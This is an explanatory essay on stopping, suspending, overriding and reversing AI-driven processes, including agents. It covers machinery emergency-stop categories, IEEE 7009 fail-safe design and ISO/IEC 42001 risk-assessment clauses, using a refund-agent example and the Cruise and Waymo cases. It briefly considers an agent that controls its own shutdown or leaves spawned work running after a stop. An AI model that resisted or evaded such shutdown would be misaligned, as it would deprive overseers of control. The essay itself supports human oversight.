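# Override, suspension and reversal of AI-driven processes, and fail-safe design under IEEE 7009 and ISO/IEC 42001

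## What it means to halt, suspend, override or reverse an AI-driven process

An AI-driven process is a business or physical process in which an AI system makes or carries out decisions. Examples are a bank's fraud filter that blocks card payments and a warehouse in which software steers the robots. Increasingly, the AI system is an agent, which acts through tools, accounts or machines over many steps, often without anyone approving each step beforehand. The organisation that runs the process needs a way to stop or overrule it, and a way to undo or repair its effects.

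Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A separate provision requires that they can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems deal with halting dangerous activities, Perez (2026) objects that such requirements rarely settle who may stop the system, when they may do so, or what counts as a safe state (one in which the risk of harm is acceptable) for it to stop in.

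People use "kill switch", "shutdown" and "rollback" for quite different things, and an organisation that has one of them may believe it has the rest. Four terms help to distinguish these actions. Halting a system ends its activity, including work already under way. Suspending it stops all or part of its activity temporarily, with the operator intending to restart it. Overriding it replaces its decision or control with that of a person or another controller. Reversing it undoes or remedies the system's effects.

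Reversal differs from rollback, which restores an earlier version of a model, its software or its data. Rollback changes only what the system will do next. Reversing the effects of its past actions often requires a compensating action, which is a new action, such as reclaiming a payment, that offsets an earlier one that can't be erased.

### A refund agent

An imaginary retailer uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due and, if it is, instructs a payment provider to send the money. It approves and pays 20 refunds a minute, averaging $80 each, or $1,600 a minute. A faulty update then leads it to approve refunds on goods that customers have kept, and a supervisor notices after ten minutes. By then the agent has issued 200 refunds worth about $16,000, some of them legitimate.

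If the supervisor halts the agent, the agent approves nothing more and abandons the requests it was working on, so the loss stops growing. The $16,000 stays in customers' accounts, and a payment instruction that the provider accepted a second before the halt will probably still go through, because the provider's systems are not part of the agent.

A suspension looks much like a halt for the first few minutes, but the company keeps the queue of waiting requests, the agent's record of its progress, and a plan for turning it back on. If valid requests keep arriving as fast as the agent was paying them, an hour's suspension leaves 1,200 customers waiting. A partial suspension would be less disruptive. The company might hold every payment over $200 and let the rest through, or let the agent keep assessing requests with payment switched off.

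Partial suspension requires a system that can distinguish the part being suspended from the rest. Perez reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages that ended on July 1.

Override can apply to a single decision or to control of the whole process. A member of staff who reads one request and changes the agent's "approve" to "refuse" has overridden a decision, while the agent carries on with the other nineteen requests that minute. If staff take over the entire queue, they have overridden the agent's control. At twenty requests a minute and three minutes of staff time per request, it would take 60 people to keep up. Changing "approve" to "refuse" after the money has gone corrects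 the record but does not recover the money.

Recovering the money requires reversal. Somebody has to identify the improper refunds, cancel those still pending, and reclaim those that have already reached customers. Restoring last week's model may make the next decision sound, but it leaves the 200 refunds unchanged. Likewise, if the update had made the agent reject valid claims, restoring the earlier model would not by itself refund those customers.

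A company can therefore have any of these capabilities without the others, and one can interfere with another. For example, the company can quickly halt the agent by revoking the credentials it uses to make payments. If the company needs those same credentials to cancel pending payments, the halt delays the reversal.

### The emergency stop in machinery

The practice of giving people a control that stops a system at once comes largely from industrial machinery, where engineers have worked out the rules in some detail. The central text is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 13850. Its current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function triggered by a single human action and meant to avert or reduce hazards to people, or damage to the machine or the work in progress.

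The emergency stop function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop holds and start commands have no effect on the stopped operations until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not itself restart the machine. The design must also allow a person to decide to press the button without having to consider what will follow. The engineer considers the effects in advance, for example by choosing how fast the machine slows down and in what order its parts shut down.

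Much of this applies to software. A clerk who sees the refund agent misbehaving should be able to stop it without first working out what will happen to half-sent payments. The rule about resetting also matters, because many server platforms restart a crashed program automatically. If a stop command only kills the agent's process, the agent may be running again within seconds.

Designers also have to decide how much a single button should stop. By default, ISO requires each emergency stop device to cover the whole machine, but it allows other arrangements where, for instance, stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or disrupt production needlessly. Similarly, the retailer's button could stop only the agent, or it could stop the payment service that human staff also use, which is more reliable but much more disruptive.

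ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute for them. It works only if a person notices the danger and reacts. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), which the EU's machinery working group approved, classifies pressure mats, light curtains and laser scanners as protective devices. They can interrupt a machine's movement, but the machine still needs an emergency stop. For the refund agent, an automatic cap on daily payments would be the equivalent of a light curtain. The paper also rejects a device common on small machines such as bench drills, in which a hinged flap with a red button covers the start and stop switches. Pressing the button pushes the flap against the stop switch, but the flap can stay open, which makes the emergency stop unavailable when someone needs it.

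In ISO 13850, "reversal" means reversing a machine's motion. An emergency stop does not include remedying any damage the machine has already done.

### Three ways of stopping

An emergency stop is a function, which is separate from how the machine comes to rest. *Standards and options for e-stops*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, calls treating the two as equivalent a common misconception. The stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define how a machine stops. The scope of the standard's sixth edition, *Safety of machinery* (2016), is the electrical, electronic and programmable equipment of machines. The standard therefore does not prescribe the software counterparts in the table below, which are an analogy.

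| Category | In a machine | In software | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators (motors, cylinders) goes off at once, and the stop is uncontrolled | Kill the processes and revoke their credentials immediately, whatever is in progress | New payments cease almost at once; some refunds may be half done, for example paid but missing from the accounts |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to rest under power, and then the power goes off | Accept no new work, finish or cancel the work in hand, save the records, then shut down and revoke credentials | The stop takes longer, and the books should balance |
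| 2 | The controller brings the machine to rest, and the power stays on | Pause the system, with its processes, memory and credentials still live | The agent can resume quickly, and it still has the means to pay |

Robot makers refine these stop categories further. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of collisions between robots and people, lists a variant of category 1 in which the controller must keep the arm on its planned path while slowing it down. *Stop Categories*, a page of Universal Robots' documentation, likewise describes the company's category 2 stop as one that maintains the trajectory. The closest equivalent in software is to let a refund that has begun finish its remaining steps in order, so that no payment goes out without an entry in the accounts.

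The first edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (1996), limited emergency stops to category 0 or category 1, depending on the machine's risk assessment. The 2015 edition keeps to those two categories. Both end with the power off, so a later fault in the controller cannot easily set the machine moving again. After a category 2 stop the machine could still move, so, according to the soft-skins study, a safety-related control system monitors that the robot stays where it stopped.

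IEC 60204-1 is slightly more permissive. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, the 2016 edition generally requires category 0 or 1 for emergency stops but makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. The exception is useful for legged robots because, as the survey points out, freezing one in mid-stride may make it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid whose emergency stop keeps the power on to achieve and hold the stop. The paper rules out category 0 and tentatively compares the response to category 1, but says a firm classification depends on whether and when the power finally goes off. If it never does, category 2 fits better. The paper adds that no machinery standard governs how a legged robot should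 stop.

If the retailer's agent takes 30 seconds to process each refund and issues 20 a minute, about ten are in progress at any moment. A category 1 stop that finishes them all therefore costs at most another $800 or so. A category 0 stop may save some of that money, but somebody must then find out which of the ten customers have received their refunds. For an ordinary fault, the controlled stop seems better, particularly if it cancels unpaid refunds instead of completing them. However, it relies on the shutdown mechanism still working properly. That assumption is weak if an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent controls its own shutdown, so cutting it off at once is safer in those cases. Category 2 is a form of suspension. It suits a brief check but not an agent the company no longer trusts, because the agent's credentials remain active.

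The analogy has a serious weakness because software, unlike a motor, seldom has a single supply that can be cut to stop it. An agent may have started other agents, left instructions in a queue or passed work to another company's service. Perez treats this as central to agentic AI, where control is divided among many actors and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Revoking the refund agent's authority to pay comes closest to cutting the power, since the agent has no other way to move money.

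Halting a robot safely takes more than withdrawing its authority. *ARC-2* (2026), a compliance scheme whose scenarios include robots that help to move patients, treats withdrawing a system's authority and physically stopping it as distinct actions, and treats the decision to stop as a risk decision in its own right. An arm holding a patient, for example, needs to make the patient safe before it stops. The scheme therefore puts the robot into a reduced mode with defined safety margins, and moves to a category 1 or 2 stop if a handover cannot finish in the time allowed. It reserves the immediate category 0 stop for breaches of hard safety limits. *ARC-2* leaves open whether withdrawing authority is itself a safety function that needs a formal reliability rating under the machinery standards. Such a rating would require builders to show how dependably the withdrawal works.

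### Two kinds of standard

ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 are engineering standards, so their requirements concern the design of a product. An inspector can check a factory press against ISO 13850 by hitting the emergency stop button, resetting it and seeing whether the press stays still. ISO divides machinery safety standards into basic standards (type A), standards for one safety aspect or safeguard across many machines (type B), and standards for a particular machine or group of machines (type C). ISO 13850 is a type B standard, and where a type C standard differs from it, the type C standard takes precedence.

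A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, including its policies, responsibilities, records and periodic reviews. An auditor checks whether the organisation meets these requirements by reading documents and questioning staff.

IEEE 7009-2024 is an engineering standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, meaning design in which a failure leads to a safe state. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its clause 8.2 requires the organisation to carry out repeated AI risk assessments, but the clause does not mention override or fail-safe design.

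The retailer could do well by one kind of standard and badly by the other. Its engineers might build an excellent stop into the refund agent, yet the agent could still pay out $96,000 an hour through the night because nobody on the late shift has the authority to use it. Or the company might keep exemplary risk assessments for an agent whose stop button leaves a second copy running. Perez argues that stopping is both an institutional and a technical practice, which depends on what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Good engineering can settle what the button interrupts, but the company still has to decide who may press it and on what evidence.

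## Fail-safe design and IEEE 7009

Fail-safe design deals with cases where nobody notices a danger in time to press an emergency stop. The system still reaches its safe state, either as a direct result of the failure or through an automatic response. Train brakes are the classic example. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes go on.

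AI systems are harder to make fail-safe because they can fail while every component is working. A driverless car may misread an unusual scene and keep driving, and since no part has broken, no mechanical fail-safe applies the brakes. The designers have to work out beforehand what could go wrong, what state the system should end up in and how it will get there.

### From hazard to safe state

Fail-safe design starts with a list of hazards, the ways the system could cause harm. According to *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), the analysis must cover a robot's particular task and location as well as its behaviour. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. Its hazards, which would be far fewer above an empty field,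 include hitting the mine's structures and, at worst, causing a fire or an explosion.

The designers then decide how much risk is acceptable. The British nuclear industry follows the ALARP principle, under which the operator reduces a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The people who make this judgement are often not the people exposed to the risk. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car, whose engineers decide what risk is tolerable for its passengers and everyone else on the road. It recommends that developers document and communicate their reasons for accepting a risk. Similarly, the retailer with the refund agent can decide to tolerate $5,000 of mistaken payments, but its customers bear the risk that the agent wrongly refuses them a refund.

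The third decision is the choice of safe state. If the mine drone fails, it retraces its path and lands where it started. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store and has graded responses. In caution mode it continues along its route more slowly. In emergency mode it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. It ends the mission if the battery falls below a set level. Halting is simple and easy to verify, but if someone has to enter the store to recover the robot, some of the risk passes to that person.

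The system also has to detect when it needs to enter the safe state. Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on detecting the limits of the conditions the system was built for. One of their examples is a ship that can steer itself only while the channel is wide enough. Its sensors may be noisy or slow, so the designers should leave a safety margin before the limit. A ship near the limit could also switch rapidly between automatic and manual control. One remedy is to treat the ship as outside its limits for a minimum period after it crosses them, even if the next reading is within them.

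After the system detects a problem, it has to move to the safe state, which takes time and may do damage. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, lists what developers should record about this transition: the trigger, the maximum delay before the response begins, the target state, how reliably the system reaches it, and the most damage they can justify on the way.

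These figures depend on one another. For the refund agent, the greatest loss is roughly

loss = r × (d + s) + c

where r is the rate at which the agent pays out, d is the time from the start of the fault to the trigger, s is the time from the trigger until the agent starts no new refunds, and c is the value of the refunds then in progress. The agent pays $1,600 a minute and has about $800 in progress at any moment. If detection takes two minutes and the response another 30 seconds, the company could lose $1,600 × 2.5 + $800, or $4,800. To keep the loss below $3,000 with the same response time, it would have to detect the fault within about 52 seconds. A supervisor who looks at the payments every ten minutes cannot do that, so the company needs either an automatic trigger or a slower agent.

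Finally, the system has to hold the safe state. For the mine drone, landing is better than hovering, because hovering would run down the battery and the drone would fall. The nuclear robot's emergency halt is "absorbing", meaning the robot does not leave it unaided. The rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine has the same purpose.

### When stopping is dangerous

An airliner at cruising altitude cannot immediately enter a safe state. It must keep flying until it can land, so its flight controls have to keep working after a failure. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. It usually relies on redundancy, such as a second computer, power supply and set of actuators that can take over from the first.

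Many systems fall somewhere in between, and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) includes a separate "fail-degraded" category for cars. Satellites can also operate in a reduced state. Hawkins and colleagues describe "safe modes" in which a satellite that has lost contact with the ground turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the earth and listens for commands. The satellite may stop its normal work, but switching it off entirely could mean losing it permanently.

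One machine often needs both fail-safe and fail-operational design. A car that responds to a fault by pulling over is fail-safe as a whole, but it needs working steering and brakes to reach the roadside, so those parts must be fail-operational at least for the length of the manoeuvre. Redundancy also protects less against a model's errors than against broken parts, because two computers running the same model will probably make the same error when processing the same scene.

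An automated system still needs to keep operating after it hands control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car after taking over. At 60 miles per hour, the car travels more than half a mile in that time. Unless the car can slow down or stop first, the automation has to cope with the fault for that whole distance.

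Deciding whether a system should stop or carry on can be hard even when engineers know the setting well. Farrell and colleagues discuss a French Army challenge in which people in a vehicle work with robots in the field. It remains unsettled what guarantees the designers could give for a robot that stops and alerts its operator when it cannot navigate, or for one that backtracks when it loses communication. Farrell and colleagues also point out that engineers can constrain a system so heavily that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

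### What IEEE 7009 covers

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, launched a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. That programme produced IEEE 7009-2024, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. IEEE authorised the project on June 15, 2017, approved the standard on May 20, 2024 and published it on July 5, 2024.

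That was much later than planned. IEEE's project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), gives December 2018 as the expected date for a draft ready for ballot and October 2019 for completion. The ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024.

In the request, the organisers also planned to include methods for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, with results "on a scale from weak to strong", and advice on improving systems that did badly. The scope that IEEE (2024) published leaves this out but is otherwise almost unchanged. It covers a practical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms, which developers, users and regulators can follow to design these mechanisms in a robust, transparent and accountable way.

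Under the original plan, a buyer might have compared two autonomous systems, such as warehouse robots, by their fail-safe grades. The published scope includes no grades, although the 45-page standard may still contain some material on testing. The catalogue of StandICT.eu, a European project that tracks digital standards, lists the standard as published but still uses the 2017 wording, so a buyer who relied on it could expect a certification scale that IEEE no longer promises.

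IEEE's published scope gives no reason for the deletion. A common scale would have been difficult to build. A drone that lands and a satellite that keeps its antenna pointed at the earth are both failing safely, but no single test compares them. Even within one type of system, Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how many tests would be enough.

Ken Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, describes it as a framework based on requirements in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short introduction to the literature behind it. The standard is available free of charge through IEEE's GET programme for AI ethics and governance standards. The index terms in its library record (IEEE, 2024) include anomalous behaviour and its onset, hazardous situations, design constraints, responsible stakeholders, and acceptable, unacceptable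 and residual risk (the risk that remains after designers have applied their safeguards). These subjects match much of the sequence from hazard to safe state, but the index terms do not establish what a designer must do about them. The published scope does not name a preferred safe state or set a time limit for reaching one.

The 2017 request describes the danger more clearly. It states that systems which "remain operational" after a malfunction can disadvantage and harm people, and that developers and operators need clear criteria for terminating compromised operations. This fits the refund agent, which does more damage the longer it runs, but fits poorly with an aircraft or a robot that is holding a patient. The published scope does not mention termination, and "fail-safe mechanisms" can include those that keep a system running.

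*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), written for a 2021 conference while the standard was still being drafted, describes the working group's aims and unresolved issues. It applies the group's approach to two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector. This is a sensible test of a general standard because designers in heavily regulated industries usually have an established process for deciding what risk is acceptable, while designers elsewhere may have to create one. The paper also names three causes of failure: environmental stress, component wear, and inadequate models of the environment. Ordinary maintenance can deal with much of the wear, but a system with an inadequate model may pass every hardware check and still act dangerously.

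The working group also compiled a list of published literature to inform its reviews of the drafts. According to Wallace, the version released with the standard contains 505 sources. About 72% are syntheses of earlier research, and most of the rest are individual studies and existing standards. Only six are classed as operational information. The total overstates how many sources the drafters of the 2024 standard had, because it includes others for a planned extension. The last version before the ballot, from June 2023, listed 322. Wallace also warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard. The list shows that the group searched widely, but it is not evidence that following IEEE 7009 prevents accidents.

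The extension, P7009.1, concerns interventions when a system behaves anomalously, and IEEE authorised it on November 12, 2024. IEEE's project page, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, lists it as an active project, not yet a standard, and Farrell and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026. Its scope moves from design to operation. It will define capabilities that form part of an organisation's safety management system, its arrangements for keeping a system safe while in use. The search terms for its literature include "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident", which are largely absent from the search for the original standard. P7009.1 may prove more useful than the original to an organisation that has to stop or overrule a running system.

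### Two driverless-car cases

In automated driving, the nearest equivalent of a safe state is the minimal risk condition, which the vehicle reaches through a minimal risk manoeuvre. For most faults, this means stopping, preferably out of traffic. Two incidents in San Francisco show how much the safety of stopping depends on the circumstances.

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to roughly seven miles per hour.

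Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The engineers found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and its software responded to side collisions by pulling out of traffic. Cruise had already recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023, telling the US road safety regulator that the software could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should have stayed still.

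Pulling over is often a good rule, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, and there is little reason to leave it there after a minor scrape. But the rule depended on the car correctly detecting what it had hit and where that person or object was now. The car had already stopped, which was the better state, and then moved because of a mistaken perception. If a system may have misinterpreted an accident, its assessment of that accident is weak evidence that moving is safe. A more cautious design would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person, until somebody had checked around and beneath it. This would block some roads unnecessarily, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

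ISO 23793-1, the standard on minimal risk manoeuvres (ISO, 2024), covers how a vehicle stops, how it then manages a sustained standstill, and how it resumes operation.

In the second incident, by contrast, some of Waymo's driverless cars stood still at junctions and in the road after a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025. In a statement a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but sometimes send the company's staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

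A single car can reasonably wait for advice at a junction, but problems arose when many cars did so at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 cars ask for help within ten minutes and the staff can answer 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are still waiting, and the last of them will wait nearly seven minutes more. A backlog like this forms whenever requests come in faster than people can answer them. Each stationary car can also obstruct other vehicles, including ambulances and fire engines.

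Safety engineers look for common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. The power cut was a common cause acting on a fleet. Hawkins and colleagues include common-cause analysis in the safety process that their guidance builds on, but the guidance deals with one autonomous system at a time and leaves out the additional effects of several working together. An operator with hundreds of cars therefore also has to ask whether a proposed safe state would still be safe if the whole fleet entered it at once.

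Harm in the Cruise case came from moving again after a stop, while disruption in the Waymo case came from staying stopped, so neither case supports a general preference for stopping or for moving. The 2017 project request for IEEE 7009 describes the risk of systems that keep operating after a malfunction, which is much closer to the Cruise problem than to the Waymo one.

### A safe state for software

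A program's inactivity is little evidence that the process it runs is safe. Friction keeps a parked car in place, but software has no equivalent resting state. When the refund agent stops, customers continue to send requests, payments already with the provider continue to clear, and any legal deadline for paying a valid refund gets closer.

Designers benefit from separating what a system must prevent from what it must keep available. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* (2014) calls a system fail-safe if its safety requirements still hold after a fault, and fail-secure if its security requirements do. In the paper's example, when a building loses power, the office doors should unlock so that people can escape, while the doors of the safes should stay locked so that nobody can remove secret documents.

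The retailer's process has both kinds of door. Authority to make payments should fail closed, as the safe does. One way to arrange this is to give the agent a payment credential that expires every minute unless a separate monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes or detects a fault, the authority lapses without anyone having to revoke it, much as a train's brakes go on when the air pressure falls. The route by which customers reach a member of staff should fail open. A safe state for the refund process might then consist of the following conditions:

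- The agent cannot start a payment.
- Every refund that it had begun is either complete in the accounts or on a list for staff to check.
- The system saves new requests with the time of arrival and tells customers to expect a delay.
- Staff can still pay urgent refunds and cancel pending ones, using credentials that do not depend on the agent.

For some processes, such as the bank's fraud filter, every default does some harm. If the filter fails open, it lets every fraudulent payment through, and if it fails closed, it blocks every payment. Suppose customers make 10,000 payments an hour, of which ten are fraudulent and average $500 each. Failing open costs up to $5,000 an hour, while failing closed blocks 9,990 honest payments, some of which may be urgent. The bank would probably do better with a degraded mode, in which a few fixed rules let small payments through and hold large ones for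 review. This is close to fail-operational design, and it requires the bank to build the rules in advance and maintain them.

The timing of a stop can matter as much as the default. An agent moving customer records between two databases may be safe to stop before or after the move, but not when half the records are in each. Its designers have to create intermediate points at which both databases are consistent, and decide whether an agent stopped between points should go forward to the next one or back to the last.

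General safety standards do not settle what should count as harm in such cases. A catalogue entry for the IEEE (2024) standard lists a reference to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide for standards writers that defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A mistaken refund fits that definition poorly, and a wrongly refused one hardly fits at all. The 2017 request for IEEE 7009 used the broader phrase "disadvantage and harm", which would cover both. The retailer would need its own list of unacceptable outcomes before it could judge whether a state was safe.

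Most safe states for software also stay safe for only a limited time. If the refund agent is off for an eight-hour night, 9,600 requests accumulate, or 480 hours of staff work. The queue may be harmless at midnight but cause the company to break its promises to customers by the end of the week. The design therefore needs a maximum duration for the safe state and an arrangement to follow it, such as paying small, well-documented claims under fixed rules while staff handle the rest.

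## ISO/IEC 42001 clause 8.2 and the guidance on override around it

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 uses risk assessment to decide which outcomes are unacceptable and what to do about them. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which is broad enough to cover both a refund made by mistake and a refund wrongly refused. An organisation may use a narrower definition, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, if that suits its sector.

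### What clause 8.2 requires

Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to carry out AI risk assessments in accordance with clause 6.1.2, "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur", and to keep a record of the results of every assessment. It does not require an override, a stop or a fail-safe mechanism.

Clause 8.2 does not require anyone to ask how a system fails, though a reader could easily think it does from a table by NIST, the US standards agency. The table matches NIST's AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and lists clause 8.2 among the passages that correspond to the outcome that a system "can fail safely". The match is reasonable in that a regular assessment is a good occasion to ask about failure.

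The wording on changes is quite broad because a change can "occur" without anyone in the company proposing it, for instance when fraudsters alter their tactics or a supplier updates a model. The parallel clause on impact assessments, 8.4, mentions only changes that are "proposed to occur". However, the standard neither defines a significant change nor sets an interval between assessments. A retailer that updates its refund agent every week could schedule one assessment a year, class each update as minor, and release a faulty one without assessing it. The retailer might even argue from the word "or" that the annual assessment is enough, although the more natural reading also requires assessments for significant changes.

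In an assessment under clause 6.1.2, the organisation identifies risks to its AI objectives, then estimates their consequences for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, their realistic likelihood. It compares the resulting level of risk with its own criteria and decides which risks to treat first. Clause 6.1.1 requires these criteria to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones but leaves the organisation to decide which risks are acceptable. Repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results.

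### From a risk assessment to a stop

Clause 8.2 can still lead to a stop through other clauses. Suppose the retailer has decided that a single fault may cost it no more than $5,000 in mistaken payments. Before it releases an update, its staff assess the risk that the new version will approve refunds on goods that customers have kept. If a supervisor checks the payments every ten minutes and needs another 30 seconds to stop the agent, the loss could reach $17,600 ($1,600 a minute for 10.5 minutes, plus the $800 in progress). That exceeds the retailer's limit, so the risk is unacceptable.

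Clause 6.1.3 then requires the retailer to choose a treatment. It could slow the agent to five refunds a minute, which would limit the loss to about $4,400 without any new stop mechanism. Staff would then have to handle the other 15 requests a minute, which would take 45 people at three minutes per request. The retailer decides instead to build a monitor and a stop that meet the earlier figures of two minutes for detection and 30 seconds for response, which limits the loss to $4,800.

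The retailer must compare its chosen controls with the 38 in Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. None of the 38 mentions a stop, an override or human oversight, so the retailer has to add its own control for the stop. It enters this control in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding any. The designated managers must approve the treatment plan and the remaining risk.

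Clauses 8.1 and 8.3 require the retailer to put the plan into practice and verify that it works. If the stop takes 90 seconds in a trial, the possible loss rises to $6,400 and the treatment has failed. The retailer must then review the treatment and update the plan. Clause 8.1 also requires the retailer to control relevant services from outside suppliers, which would include the payment provider.

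Suppose that six months later the monitor misses a fault for ten minutes. The retailer has failed to meet its own two-minute requirement, which is a nonconformity under clause 10.2. The retailer must correct the failure, "deal with the consequences", consider the causes, find out whether something similar could happen elsewhere, and review whether any corrective action worked. Dealing with the consequences is the closest the main clauses come to requiring reversal. It would presumably include reclaiming improper refunds, but the clause does not specify how much the retailer must recover or how soon.

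An auditor who followed the refund agent through these clauses might see the following records.

| Clause | Record | Contents for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 and 6.1.2 | Risk criteria and assessment method | One fault may cost no more than $5,000 in mistaken payments |
| 8.2 | Results of each assessment | A dated assessment of the update, with a possible loss of $17,600 |
| 6.1.3 | Statement of applicability, treatment plan and approvals | The monitor and the stop, the reasons for them, and a manager's acceptance of a possible $4,800 loss |
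| 8.1 and 8.3 | Results of the treatment | The trial in which the stop took 90 seconds, the revised plan and a second trial |
| 10.2 | Nonconformities, actions and their results | The fault that the monitor missed, its cause, the refunds reclaimed, and evidence that the correction worked |

These records are useful mainly because the retailer committed to figures at the start. If it had never set a detection time, an auditor could call the ten-minute delay a nonconformity only by showing that it broke some other requirement. The standard counts "generally implied" expectations as requirements, but the retailer could easily dispute what was implied. And if the assessment never considers a runaway agent, the later clauses won't cover that risk.

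### The passages on intervention

The standard mentions intervention in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. The guidance on design and development (B.6.1.3) advises organisations to consider human oversight requirements, including the necessary processes and tools. It also lists "usability and controllability" among the matters to consider.

B.6.2.7, on technical documentation, suggests a plan for managing failures, which could describe a rollback or "turning off features of the AI system". Turning off a feature would be a partial suspension. Because the guidance is about documents, a company could follow it by writing down an untested rollback procedure. B.6.2.7 also suggests recording who is responsible for operating the system, especially for handling the effects of failures.

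Under B.8.2, the information that an organisation can give users includes "how and when to override the system". This presupposes that the system has an override, so a supplier whose system has none could leave the item out.

B.9.3 comes closest to describing the authority to stop a system. As one form of human oversight, it suggests reviewers who check the system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions, and it says people in such roles should be trained and understand their duties. However, a reviewer who can change one refund from "approve" to "refuse" may have no power to halt the agent. None of the four passages sets a time limit for intervening or identifies a safe state.

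The "normative" label on Annexes A and B is misleading, because the term usually marks the binding parts of a standard. Annex A states at the start that organisations need not use all its controls and may design their own, though they must justify excluding a control in the statement of applicability. Annex B is weaker. Clause 6.1.3 requires organisations to consider its guidance, but under B.1 they need not document or justify which parts they follow.

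All four passages on intervention are guidance in Annex B. The retailer could therefore adopt the Annex A control on objectives for responsible use, list "fairness" and "reliability" as its objectives, and appoint no reviewers with authority to override the agent. Its statement of applicability would show that it had adopted the control, and it would not have to explain why it had no such reviewers. An auditor could still ask whether the retailer had considered the guidance, and whether its risk assessment pointed to a need for reviewers.

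The word "control" adds to the confusion because in ISO/IEC 42001 it means any measure that maintains or modifies risk, such as a policy or a training course. A company can therefore have all its listed controls in place even if no one is able to control the agent.

### What a certificate shows

A certified organisation could comply with the standard without a working way to stop its AI system. The retailer that slows its agent to five refunds a minute has treated the risk in another way. A retailer with a higher tolerance for losses could accept the risk as it stands if the designated managers approve. Organisations also set the scope of their own management systems under clause 4.3, so the certificate might cover the retailer's customer-service chatbot but not its refund agent.

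If the retailer's treatment plan includes a stop that nobody has checked, an auditor who notices should raise it, because clause 8.3 requires the retailer to verify that the plan is effective. A satisfactory trial from last spring, however, is evidence only of how the stop worked then, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), these requirements support the bodies' competence, consistency and reliability. This should make the audits better, but the bodies still certify the management system. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses on an organisation's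 practices and processes, from the EU's AI Act, which focuses on individual AI systems.

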